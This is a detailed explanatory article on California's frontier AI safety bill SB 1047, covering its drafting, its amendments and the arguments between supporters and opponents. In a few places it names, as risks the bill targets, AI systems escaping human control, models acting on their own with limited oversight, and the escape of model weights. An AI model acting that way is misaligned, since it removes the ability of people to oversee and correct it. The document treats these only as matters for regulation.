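# California's SB 1047: how the frontier AI safety bill was drafted, amended and passed

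## Where the bill came from: SB 294 and the first text of SB 1047

California Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) was a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat. It would have required developers of the most expensive artificial intelligence models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage to critical infrastructure. The Legislature passed it at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

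Every version of the text uses a few technical terms. During training, a computer adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The usual measure of the computing required is the total number of arithmetic operations, called FLOPs (floating-point operations). Fine-tuning means changing an existing model's weights by training it further on additional data, which usually takes far less computing than training from scratch. Some companies, including Meta, publish their models' weights. Anyone can then download such an open-weight model, run it and fine-tune it, and the company cannot recall the copies. This made open-weight models difficult to address in a bill about developers' duties to the public.

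A California bill goes first through the house where it was introduced, which for SB 1047 was the Senate. Policy committees consider its substance, an appropriations committee considers its cost, and then the full house votes. The appropriations committee can place expensive bills on a "suspense file" and decide on them later. The Senate committee did this with SB 1047 on May 6, 2024, and set a hearing for May 16, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024). A bill that passes then goes through the same steps in the other house. If that house changes the text, the first must vote again to accept the changes, a step called concurrence. The governor can sign the bill, veto it or, as ABC News noted in *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*, let it become law unsigned. Legislators can amend a bill at most of these stages, and the version history of the California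 Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) lists ten amended texts between March 20 and August 22.

### SB 294

Senator Scott Wiener had published a first attempt, SB 294, in September 2023. It was an intent bill, which states what the Legislature means to enact later and creates no duties itself. He chose this form partly because of the timing. His office explained in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* that an intent bill could not move through the normal process at that stage of the year, but that lawmakers sometimes used one to gather reactions before adding the full text. Wiener thought people would comment more usefully once he had "put legislative text in print". Nearly a year later, he told the legal scholar Kevin Frazier in an interview (Frazier, Wiener and Patja (2024), *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB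 1047*) that SB 294's only purpose had been to get feedback.

The core of the outline was a set of risk plans. Companies that used more than a certain amount of computing to train a model would have to tell the state which dangers they tested for, how they meant to improve the tests, what they would do if warning signs appeared, and when they would consider it dangerous to add unpredictable new capabilities. The plans would have to cover malicious use and unintended consequences. A reviewing body would assess them and carry out audits where needed. Companies that failed to take appropriate precautions would face "strong liability". Cloud companies would have to check the identity of customers who rented enough computing to train a frontier model, and the state would build CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and smaller developers.

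SB 294 was less than three pages long, TIME reported, and it named no computing threshold. The law firm Akin pointed out in *California Senate Bill 294* (2023) that it also did not define "frontier" models. Wiener had not settled whether companies or individual staff should be liable, or which agency would do the reviews. "I don't think there's an agency that, tomorrow, could implement this," he told TIME.

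But supporters argued from the start for acting before any harm had occurred. Wiener compared AI with social media, which he thought society had adopted without first looking at the risks. Katja Grace, lead researcher at AI Impacts, argued in the senator's release that regulation usually trails the harms of a new technology, and that with advanced AI the delay would be "unacceptably dangerous". Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that advised on the outline, argued more narrowly that laboratories could remove most of the risk and keep almost all of the benefit if they had clear policies for spotting dangerous capabilities early and responding to them. The risk plans in SB 294 are close to a statutory version of that idea.

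The plan in September was to fill SB 294 with detailed text by January. Wiener instead put the full text into a new bill, SB 1047, and SB 294 never advanced, as BABL AI's *California Bill Calls for AI Regulation and Proposed Research Cloud* (2023) records in a later update. Wiener's next AI safety bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), also began as a statement of intent.

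### Who wrote SB 1047

In the California legislature, the "author" of a bill is the legislator who carries it, and its "sponsors" are outside organizations that back it and often help draft it. SB 1047 had three sponsors. One was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit directed by Dan Hendrycks. The others were Encode Justice, a youth organization concerned with AI, and Economic Security California Action, a progressive economic group.

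Wiener told Frazier that he had begun work about a year and a half before August 2024, or around early 2023. Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to the bill, quotes a New York Times report that he got the idea at "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where researchers, founders and activists discussed the technology. Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, gave a similar account to 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with a podcast. He said Wiener published the intent bill first, then looked for organizations to help turn it into legislation, and that the three sponsors put "technical meat on the bones".

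Sources disagree about how much of the bill the sponsors wrote. Pirate Wires, a technology publication critical of the bill, asserted in July 2024 that the Action Fund had written it "in all but name". Calvin had earlier said on The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod* that the sponsors gave technical advice and suggested language, while Wiener and his legislative director made the final decisions. Calvin has a stake in the question, but the evidence for Pirate Wires's claim is weak, since it relied mainly on that same podcast and on Hendrycks's close knowledge of the text. SB 294 is also evidence against the claim. That outline already included the risk plans, the reviewing body, the customer checks and the public cluster, and according to Calvin the sponsors joined later. The sponsors most plausibly shaped the many details added between September and February.

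The accounts also differ slightly on how the Action Fund began. On the podcast, Calvin said the center created it partly because policymakers, including Wiener, kept making inquiries and the center's tax status limited how much policy work it could do. He later told Pirate Wires that the fund was created after Wiener had approached them about co-sponsoring. In the publication's corrected chronology, Wiener contacted the center, the center set up the fund, and Wiener then invited the fund to co-sponsor. In both versions, Wiener made the first approach.

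Pirate Wires also questioned Hendrycks's motives, because he had co-founded Gray Swan, a company selling AI safety tools, and might profit from the demand for compliance that the bill would create. Hendrycks replied that Gray Swan did not intend to offer the audits in question. Astral Codex Ten reports that he gave away about $20 million of equity in an AI company after the accusation.

AI companies also had some influence on the first text. Wiener told Albergotti (2024), in *California leads in U.S. efforts to rein in AI*, that he had spent nearly a year in meetings and made "quite a few changes" before introducing the bill, some of them suggested by people who leaned toward faster AI development. He had discussed the bill with OpenAI and Anthropic but would not say whether they supported it.

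### The text of February 7, 2024

Wiener introduced SB 1047 just over three months after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, and he told KQED that the bill drew heavily on it. The clearest borrowing is the threshold of 10^26 training operations. MultiState's *California's Focus on AI Development* notes that the order used the same figure to identify the most advanced models. Wiener's office estimated in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* that training at this scale would cost over $100 million, and said that no existing system was as powerful. The bill's list of dangers also follows the order, as Calvin explained to 80,000 Hours. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, severe cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control. Wiener repeated federal policy in a state law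 because he thought an executive order "has its limits" and had little confidence that Congress would pass anything stronger.

In its first form, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) applied to "covered models". These were models above the 10^26 line, along with models of similar performance or general capability, a definition that later amendments changed considerably. Everything else hung on whether a covered model had a "hazardous capability". A model had one if people could use it to cause any of these harms, and if the harm would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model:

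- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- at least $500 million of damage from a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a person
- other threats to public safety of comparable severity

A capability counted even if it emerged only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out.

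Before starting to train a covered model, the developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", a finding that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one. The finding had to leave a margin for safety and account for possible modifications after training. The duty fell on the developer of the original model because the text exempted derivative models, meaning copies, modified versions and combinations with other software.

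If the answer was yes, the developer had to certify this under penalty of perjury to the Frontier Model Division, a new state office, and explain the basis for its conclusion. It was then exempt from most of the bill's duties but still had to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, so the text relied partly on comparison. A developer could make the determination if its model would score lower, on every relevant benchmark, than a smaller model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities, or than another model that already had a positive determination. This suited companies behind the leaders, but a company training the most capable model so far could not have used it, because there would be no stronger model to compare with.

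If the developer could not make the determination, the full duties applied before training began. The developer had to protect the weights against theft, including by sophisticated attackers, and be able to shut the model down promptly. It had to write a safety and security protocol for managing the risk of critical harm, give the state a copy and review it every year. It also had to follow official guidance and industry best practice, and it could not begin training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

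After training, the developer tested the model. If the results supported a positive determination, it had a second chance to certify one and be freed from the heavier requirements. Otherwise it had to put reasonable safeguards against critical harm in place before releasing the model, and it could not release it while an unreasonable risk remained. A senior executive then had to certify compliance each year.

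Under the February text, a determination was unreasonable, and gave the developer no protection, if the developer ignored a foreseeable risk or a foreseeable weakness in its tests. A risk or weakness was foreseeable if, by the time of release, another developer of a comparable model or one of several government and standards bodies had already identified it. A company could therefore lose its exemption because of what a competitor had found.

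The February text had no allowance for honest mistakes about the determination, but Wiener soon added one. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the March 20 version, describes a clause for developers who got the determination wrong in good faith. They would still count as compliant if they reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until they met the other duties. The whole determination mechanism, by then called the "limited duty exemption", disappeared in June.

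### What changed between the outline and the bill

| Subject | SB 294 outline, September 2023 | SB 1047, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training computation, amount left open | More than 10^26 operations, or similar capability |
| Risk plans | Required of all frontier developers | Safety and security protocol, unless the developer made a positive safety determination |
| State review | A body that assesses plans and conducts audits | Frontier Model Division, which reviews certifications and issues guidance |
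| Liability | "Strong liability" for failing to take precautions | Lawsuits by the Attorney General, with penalties tied to development cost |
| Cloud companies | Customer checks | Customer checks, record-keeping and a shutdown capability |
| CalCompute | Cluster in the public university system | Cluster commissioned by the Department of Technology |

The largest addition was the positive safety determination, because it exempted some developers from duties that the outline had imposed on all frontier developers. The February text also added provisions on shutting models down, protecting whistleblowers and certifying under penalty of perjury, none of which appeared in Wiener's summary of SB 294. Another new rule required developers and cloud companies to publish uniform prices and not discriminate unlawfully among customers.

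The first text of SB 1047 cut back two parts of the outline. It dropped the state's own auditors. Developers would instead audit themselves, using third parties "as appropriate", and the new division would accredit outside certifiers. The promise of strong liability became mainly a power for the Attorney General to sue. A court could award damages to people harmed, but the text set no new liability standard for victims' own lawsuits, and Wiener told Albergotti that he did not mean to replace remedies that might already exist under common law. The bill now relied more on duties that a developer could be penalized for breaking before anyone was hurt.

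### Cloud customer checks and CalCompute

The customer checks applied to operators of large computing clusters, which the text defined by the speed of their internal network and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running continuously at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in a little under twelve days. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator had to record the customer's identity, business purpose, means of payment, contact details and internet addresses. It also had to assess whether the customer meant to deploy a covered model, repeat the checks every year, keep the records for seven years and be able to shut everything down in an emergency. CalChamber, the state chamber of commerce, called the checks "unreasonable and invasive", but they stayed in the final text. By then the Frontier Model Division had been removed from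 the bill, leaving the Attorney General as the official who could demand the records.

CalCompute changed more. The February text required the Department of Technology to hire consultants to create a cluster that the state would own and host, for research on safe AI and for "equitable innovation". The plan depended on the Legislature funding it in a later budget. Wiener told Albergotti that similar public programs had served academic researchers, but this one would also give startups cheap or free computing to build large models. He did not give a number when asked how many chips he had in mind.

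It is unclear who came up with CalCompute. Astral Codex Ten's anonymous sources credit Economic Security, and the blog describes SB 1047 as a merger of that group's wish list with the safety advocates'. But CalCompute was already in SB 294, which Wiener published before he recruited the sponsors, if Calvin's chronology is right. Wiener's office said at the time that CalCompute built on a Stanford proposal for a national research cloud. Economic Security may have been advising Wiener earlier than Calvin's account implies.

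By August 2024 the plan was more modest. In the digest reproduced by CalMatters, the final bill calls for a consortium within the Government Operations Agency to develop a framework for creating CalCompute. SB 53, which became law in 2025, sets up a consortium for the same task, according to AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025).

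## The supporters' case and the duties it produced: thresholds, safety protocols and shutdown

Wiener and the sponsors had to explain why the state should be able to act against a company that had not yet hurt anyone. The fullest statement of their case is an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for its June 18, 2024, hearing. The Senate had already passed the bill 32 to 1. The committee agreed with the bill's purpose but rewrote much of its text.

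### The case for acting before harm

The committee argued that the bill required little that companies had not already promised. It wrote that the bill's risk assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines, as well as procedures that the developers claimed to follow. A coalition of supporters said the bill built on companies' voluntary commitments to the White House. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had also signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A company that kept its commitments would face little extra burden under the bill beyond some paperwork and an auditor's fee.

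Supporters argued that companies' incentives justified a law even if the companies already ran the tests. The analysis opens with a June 2024 letter in which current and former employees of AI companies wrote that the companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and that the companies' own governance arrangements would not change this. A company that delays a release to finish testing may lose customers to one that does not. A legal duty on every large developer removes part of that pressure.

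Katja Grace had already argued in 2023 that regulation trails a technology's harms. The committee quoted two further reasons not to wait from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank: nobody can reliably predict what a new system will be able to do, and models spread quickly. The case against waiting is stronger for the harms SB 1047 addresses than for most product risks. Damages can compensate the buyer of a faulty car and deter other carmakers, but they cannot undo an epidemic, and a court cannot collect more than a company owns.

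The case was weaker on evidence. The committee thought it "possible, but unlikely" that OpenAI's GPT-4 could cause a harm of this size, and it conceded that models above the bill's threshold might be completely harmless. The argument therefore rested on a forecast, which justifies light precautions more easily than burdensome ones. Wiener was still calling the bill "reasonable, light-touch" in late August, at a news conference that Fortune (2024) reported. Whether he was right depends on which models the bill covered and what it required of their developers.

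### The computing and cost thresholds

The February definition covered models above 10^26 FLOP and models of similar performance, but the similar-performance part soon changed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March text described a shorter version that measured similarity by common benchmarks. A more important change came in the April 16 version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which compared smaller models with a fixed standard, the performance of a 10^26 FLOP model in 2024.

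Developers keep finding ways to get more performance from the same amount of computing. A performance standard fixed in 2024 would therefore have covered smaller and cheaper models every year, eventually including those of startups and universities. People who think the danger lies in what a model can do, whatever it cost, would want this, but a small developer would see an open-ended liability.

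Wiener sided with the small developers. The amended bill dropped the clause on similar performance and covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP and the computing cost more than $100 million. The June 5 text shows the deleted wording, which matches that of April 16, next to its replacement, so the cost test was new on June 5 and the Senate had passed the bill without it. Wiener's office had used the $100 million figure in February, but only to describe the models the bill would reach. According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, supporters of AI regulation complained that covering only the largest and best-financed models weakened the bill and would shorten its useful life.

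The computing test of 10^26 operations and the cost test of $100 million coincide when 10^18 operations cost $1. A chip that sustains 4×10^14 operations per second, a plausible rate for a leading AI chip of 2024, performs 1.44×10^18 in an hour, so the tests coincide when it rents for $1.44 an hour. Above that rent, any model that passes the computing test also passes the cost test. At $1 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $69 million, so a developer could use up to 1.44×10^26 operations before the bill applied.

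The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) judged in July that the bill's computing and dollar thresholds were about equal, but they would probably not have stayed so. If computing became cheaper, the dollar threshold would determine which models were covered, and the bill raised that threshold with inflation from 2026. Developers made their own estimates of the computing cost, excluding salaries and data, from average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training. A company with its own chips therefore could not use its lower internal costs to avoid the threshold.

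The Assembly committee worried that any fixed threshold would become outdated. It wrote that models trained with 10^25 operations might one day be dangerous, and the European Union already used 10^25 as its comparable threshold. Alternatively, models trained with 10^26 operations might prove harmless while developers moved on to 10^28. The committee therefore gave the Frontier Model Division the power to change the computing threshold by regulation from 2027. This power later moved to the Government Operations Agency.

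But only the Legislature could change the $100 million threshold, so the agency's power was effective only for narrowing the bill. The agency could exempt models by raising the computing threshold. If it lowered that threshold to 10^25, the bill would still cover only models that cost over $100 million, and a 10^25 model costs about $10 million at the price worked out above. The agency therefore could not use the power to cover cheap but dangerous models, though the committee had cited them as a reason for creating it. The committee recognized that a fall in prices might require new legislation, and it used the fixed dollar figure to reassure startups.

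The division could now decide which companies had to comply, and under the committee's amendments it would also accredit their auditors. To supervise it, the committee created a Board of Frontier Models with five members, including one each from the open-source community, industry and academia. The final text expanded the board to nine members and required it to approve the agency's regulations before they took effect. The governor's five appointees would include experts on weapons, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Industry kept a seat, but no member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated, which would have excluded most people at the leading developers.

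### Fine-tuned models and a gap in the final text

If a company keeps training another company's model, at some point the result is more its own work than the original developer's. Until June, the bill set no such point, and a fine-tuned model stayed a "derivative" of the original however much training it received. The June 5 text set the threshold at 25 percent of the computing used to train the original. Two weeks later the committee replaced this with a fixed 3×10^25 FLOP. For an original trained with 10^26 operations, the fixed figure is 30 percent, close to the earlier rule. For a 10^27 model it is only 3 percent, so responsibility would pass to the second company much sooner.

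The committee doubted whether even this was workable, because fine-tuning can change a model with very little computing. It cited leaked figures indicating that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. OpenAI's guidance suggested that 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, were enough to start changing a model's behavior, which is one part in 65 million of the training data. The original developer would be responsible for all fine-tuning from that amount up to 3×10^25 operations, and the committee wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible."

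In August, the Legislature added a $10 million floor to the fine-tuning rule. The table applies the definitions in force before 2027 to hypothetical models.

| Hypothetical model | Computing | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 2×10^26 | $150 million | Covered |
| New model, trained when computing is cheap | 2×10^26 | $80 million | Not covered |
| New model, trained inefficiently | 9×10^25 | $200 million | Not covered |
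| Covered model, heavily fine-tuned by a second company | 4×10^25 | $40 million | New covered model; the second company is its developer |
| Covered model, moderately fine-tuned | 2×10^25 | $20 million | Derivative; the original developer keeps its duties |
| Covered model, lightly fine-tuned | 10^24 | $1 million | Unclear |

The last row describes by far the most common case. In the July 3 text, a copy fine-tuned with up to 3×10^25 operations was a derivative, whatever the cost. In August, the drafters added the $10 million floor to the definition of a covered model, where it could only help companies that fine-tune. They also added it to section 22602(f)(3), which defines derivatives. Read literally, that section makes a fine-tuned copy a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, and it leaves the status of cheaper copies undefined.

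A cheap copy is probably not itself a covered model, even though somebody spent over $100 million on training it. If that spending counted, unmodified copies would be covered models too, and the bill would have had no reason to list them separately as derivatives. Another clause counts a copy "combined with other software" as a derivative, which might include many commercial products.

The more convincing answer is that the original developer stayed responsible through the original model. The developer had to assess what fine-tuning could do to that model, and a harm counted if the model had "materially enabled" it. This closes most of the gap. But the duties to report incidents and to be able to shut models down applied to covered models and derivatives, so a developer could have argued that its own cheaply fine-tuned versions were exempt.

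This looks like a drafting mistake. If the aim was to treat expensive fine-tuned copies as new covered models and all others as derivatives, the second definition needed to include copies that cost $10 million or less. Because of the veto, no court had to settle the question.

### Critical harm

The February test of "hazardous capability" counted only harms that would be much harder to cause without a covered model. The committee warned that the maker of a robot that went on a stabbing spree could reply that anyone can pick up a knife. Wiener and the sponsors said they had meant only to exclude information that people could easily find elsewhere. The committee rewrote the bill around "critical harm", meaning harm that a model or its derivative caused or enabled, and added a narrower exclusion for public information.

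The final definition kept the four kinds of harm from February but changed two of them. Cyberattacks and harm by models acting with limited human oversight now counted if they caused either $500 million of damage or mass casualties, a term for which the bill never set a number. The July text covered cyberattacks only when a model gave precise instructions for them, so a model that carried out an attack itself might not have been covered. The August text included both cases. For models acting with limited human oversight, the conduct now had to match a crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

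A developer was not responsible for information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than a covered model. This wording partly addressed the committee's concern that dangerous information online might itself have come from another advanced AI. The bill also excluded harm caused by a larger software system if the model had not materially contributed to the harm.

### The end of the limited duty exemption

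The April 16 text made the assessment for the limited duty exemption optional, but the California Chamber of Commerce still objected to its timing. The Chamber called the rule a "catch-22" because a developer has to train a model to test it, yet could not start training until it had decided whether the model was safe enough for the exemption. In its view, the bill would stop companies from training frontier models at all.

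The second part of this was wrong, because a developer that could not claim the exemption could still train its model if it followed the full set of rules. But the Chamber was right that a developer at the frontier could hardly have qualified before training. The committee agreed that the timing was confusing and abolished the exemption, so every developer of a covered model now had to write a protocol and assess the risks. The committee also argued that exempting some covered models completely made little sense, since the bill was based on the assumption that models above a certain size are inherently risky.

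*Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, took the risks seriously but regretted the exemption's removal, arguing that it made the bill more costly without improving safety. That is a fair point about a developer that spends $100 million on a mediocre model. But the cost test had already limited the bill to companies that could afford the paperwork, and the exemption had let developers certify themselves out of nearly all oversight.

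The committee also closed a loophole for derivative models. Derivatives had been exempt from most duties even when they belonged to the original developer, so a company could have copied its model to different hardware and claimed that the copy was exempt.

### What developers had to do

The safety and security protocol remained the main duty before training. In the final text, it had to:

- specify protections that would meet the developer's duty of reasonable care, in enough detail for an outsider to check compliance
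- set out a testing procedure for the model and its derivatives, including the risks from later modifications
- consider whether someone could use the model to build another dangerous one
- state when the developer would shut the model down
- explain how the developer could change the protocol

The developer also had to make senior staff responsible for following the protocol. Under the August text, it no longer had to send the state a full copy, but it had to publish a redacted one and give the Attorney General the full one on request. The public gained from this change, but the section on testing became weaker. Earlier versions required developers to name in advance the specific test results that would be good enough. The final text required only a procedure for evaluating the risk with reasonable care.

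Before releasing a model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It also had to take reasonable care to add safeguards and to make the model's actions traceable to it. Earlier versions of the bill required developers to "refrain" from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk. The committee thought this might mean only that they had to try, so it replaced the wording with a plain prohibition.

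The committee also removed a ban on starting to train a model while an unreasonable risk remained. From June on, the bill did not prohibit any training run outright, although developers still had to take measures against the risks beforehand. In July, the bill's prohibition on using dangerous models covered commercial and public use. The final August text extended it to any use beyond training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance, so a company could not have used a dangerous model even for its own internal projects.

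The committee made outside audits, previously optional, compulsory from 2028, and a developer would have needed an accredited auditor's certificate before releasing a model. In July, a yearly audit replaced the certificate, so the auditor could no longer hold up a release. The final text moved the start date up to January 2026 and required developers to publish a redacted report. But the state's binding rules for auditors were not due until January 2027, so the first audits would have had to rely on general best practice.

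The bill required developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it or having good reason to believe it had happened. Incidents included the theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of controls, and a model acting without a user's request. The committee limited the duty to events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, so a chatbot's ordinary mistakes did not count.

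### Full shutdown

From February, the bill required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping a model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer in the custody, control or possession of "a person". The bill did not specify which person. The duty was manageable if that person was the developer, but open-source developers feared it meant anyone, in which case no company could have published a model's weights.

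The June 5 text limited the duty to computers held by the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster. It also excluded models received under a license granted to everyone without negotiation, as open-source licenses usually are. The Chamber found this exclusion hard to interpret and still insufficient. The committee then replaced the whole definition in a version that LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) dates June 20. Shutdown now meant stopping a covered model, its training, and any derivatives the developer controlled. The committee explained that a developer could do this by stopping the hardware and did not have to build a "kill switch" into the model.

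The bill was still ambiguous because the words "controlled by a developer" applied to derivatives but not to the covered model itself. The August amendments applied them to both. They also required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, for instance if a utility depended on the model. Each developer would set the conditions for a shutdown in its own protocol.

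Once a developer had published a model's weights, the duty to shut down no longer covered other people's copies. Supporters had therefore given up the final safeguard for open-weight models, and developers had to find any danger in the assessment before release.

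## The opponents' case and Anthropic's alternative

Most of the public argument over SB 1047 took place between June and August 2024, and much of it concerned the July 3 version of the bill. Supporters and critics both misdescribed that version on important points, including when the state could sue a company.

### What the July text allowed

The July 3 version of the bill gave the Frontier Model Division no power to license models, fine companies or sue them. The division would review developers' certifications, publish summaries of its findings along with anonymized incident reports, and advise the Attorney General on possible violations. It would also describe the kinds of AI incident that might justify a state of emergency, and it could charge fees to cover its costs. Its clearest power to make binding rules was over the computing thresholds, starting in 2027.

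Most of the division's influence would have come through guidance. It could issue standards on the "more specific components" of developers' duties. Developers only had to "consider" these standards, but a company that ignored them might have had to explain why in court. The division would also draft model jury instructions, which the state's Judicial Council could adopt or reject. The instructions had to address how a jury should decide whether a developer's safety protocol was worse than, comparable to or better than those of similar companies.

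A developer had to certify its compliance within 30 days of first releasing a model and every year while the model stayed in use. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the yearly certification under penalty of perjury. It had to describe the critical harms the model might reasonably cause or enable, the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent them, and how the officer had checked compliance.

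The Attorney General could sue a developer for breaking any of its duties, even if the model had hurt nobody. The penalty was up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for later ones. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, those limits were $10 million and $30 million. The penalties applied to violations from January 2026.

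A court could order a developer to modify, shut down or delete a model only if the model had already caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or if it posed an imminent threat to public safety. One injury would have been enough, because the harm did not have to be a critical harm. An earlier version, described by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), put the same condition on damages. The July text did not, though a claim for compensation presupposes a loss. Before any harm or imminent threat, therefore, the state could penalize a company for weak testing but probably could not force it to test better.

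### Liability for misuse by others

The startup investor Y Combinator opposed the bill in June in a letter signed by more than 140 AI startup founders, according to Politico's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024) quotes the letter as placing responsibility for misuse "with those who abuse these tools, not with the developers who create them". The founders argued that developers often cannot predict what people will do with a model, and that liability for unintended misuse would discourage investment in research.

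In a July 1 reply, Wiener (2024) pointed out that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer under ordinary tort law. He called the bill's liability much narrower, because only the Attorney General could sue, and only if a developer had neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe then occurred.

The last part was wrong, because the civil penalty required no catastrophe in the July text or in the version current when Wiener wrote. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) was therefore right to tell him on August 2 that the bill created new civil liability. The firm also argued that existing tort law applies only partly to software companies, because contracts with users often bar negligence claims for purely economic losses. That limit matters in a dispute with a business customer, but it would matter much less after a mass-casualty attack, because the victims would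 have no contract with the developer and their losses would not be purely economic.

Y Combinator's letter was misleading in a different way. Under the July text, misuse alone did not make a developer liable, since the Attorney General had to show that the developer had broken one of its duties. But those duties included looking for dangerous ways other people might use the model and taking reasonable steps to prevent them. Y Combinator rejected the principle that developers should have such duties, so rewording the bill would not have satisfied it.

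Andreessen Horowitz also argued against regulating developers on the grounds that federal law already makes it a crime to build biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks, and that American regulation has usually begun when a product reaches consumers, leaving companies free to experiment before then. The criminal laws are a weak substitute for the bill because they punish the attacker and give a developer little reason to check what its model can do. The argument about timing is stronger, because the July text required a protocol, security measures and a shutdown capability before training began, even for a model that its developer might never release.

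### Perjury and prison

Y Combinator also claimed that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called this a scare tactic. He wrote that perjury requires knowingly making a false statement under oath, so an honest mistake or a wrong prediction about a model would not count.

He was right about the law, and Andreessen Horowitz later conceded that he was "generally correct". He was less careful when he told Politico that the bill would not send anyone to prison. An executive who knowingly lied in a certification could have been prosecuted, and according to the July text's own summary, the bill expanded the crime of perjury.

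The firm was more persuasive in objecting to the certifications that executives had to swear to. It argued that estimating the size of a possible catastrophe, or the chance that a protocol will fail, takes judgment. Lawyers would advise executives to list every conceivable risk, and the state would learn very little from the certifications. The firm compared this with financial disclosure, citing research in which analysts made worse decisions once the volume of disclosures passed a certain level. It also complained that developers would have to certify risks before their products were commercially available, but the July text required the certifications only after release.

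### Startups and open models

Wiener said the bill did not apply to startups because it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Andreessen Horowitz replied that many AI startups had raised more than that. But the test counted only the cost of computing for a single model, and a startup's total funding pays for much more. Wiener's claim was still slightly too strong, because a startup that spent more than $100 million on one training run would have had the same duties as Google.

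The firm also misread the bill's definitions when it claimed that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. A startup that built an app on someone else's model, or fine-tuned it with fewer than the threshold of 3×10^25 operations, had only a derivative, and the duties stayed with the original developer.

The firm had a point about heavier fine-tuning, because the bill set no minimum cost for it in July, and cheaper computing could have brought more startups over the threshold. But the firm used the wrong threshold to support its warning. It counted three existing models above 3×10^25 operations (GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Llama 3.1 405B) and predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within a year. Their developers had trained these models from scratch, so the higher threshold of 10^26 operations applied.

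Critics said the bill would also hurt startups by discouraging larger companies from publishing their weights. Part of this fear came from the ambiguous shutdown rule, which Wiener said was never meant to cover copies outside the developer's control. The ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm was a more serious obstacle to publishing weights, because that risk included harm from copies modified by other people, which the developer could not control.

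Wiener pointed to a new advisory committee on open-source AI as a protection, while Andreessen Horowitz feared that its guidelines would become extra rules. Both exaggerated the committee's importance. Its guidelines were for open models that could not cause critical harm, and otherwise it could only give advice. A company could still publish a large model if it had good evidence that the model was safe. If nobody knew how to produce such evidence, the cautious choice was to keep the weights private.

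### Immature science and federal responsibility

Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, opposed the bill because of this uncertainty. Lofgren (2024) wrote to Wiener on August 7 that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that no standardized tests existed for deciding whether a model could cause a critical harm. She also wrote that the bill required companies to follow guidance that did not yet exist from industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency.

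Wiener (2024) answered four days later that NIST had recently published a detailed draft, and that a legislature waiting for complete standards would never act. He could have added that the July text only required developers to consider the guidance. But that would not have fully answered Lofgren's objection, because the same text required every protocol to name specific tests and results that would be "sufficient to provide reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk. A developer could not copy these from an established standard, and risked a penalty if the Attorney General later thought them inadequate.

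Lofgren also thought the bill neglected demonstrated problems such as discrimination and deepfakes in favor of hypothetical ones. Wiener listed nine other California bills that addressed demonstrated problems of this kind. He also disputed that the larger dangers were hypothetical, citing experts who said AI models were quickly becoming useful for building biological weapons. That evidence supported taking precautions with the next generation of models more than it showed that models already on sale were dangerous.

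Eight California Democrats in the House, including Lofgren, took their concerns to Governor Newsom on August 15. Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the Speaker of the Assembly that this kind of regulation should be left to the federal government. They wanted federal rules on the physical tools needed to make weapons. They argued that a California law could not stop someone in another state from publishing a dangerous model that Californians could download. Controls on equipment might well be more effective against biological weapons, but a cyberattack needs no special materials.

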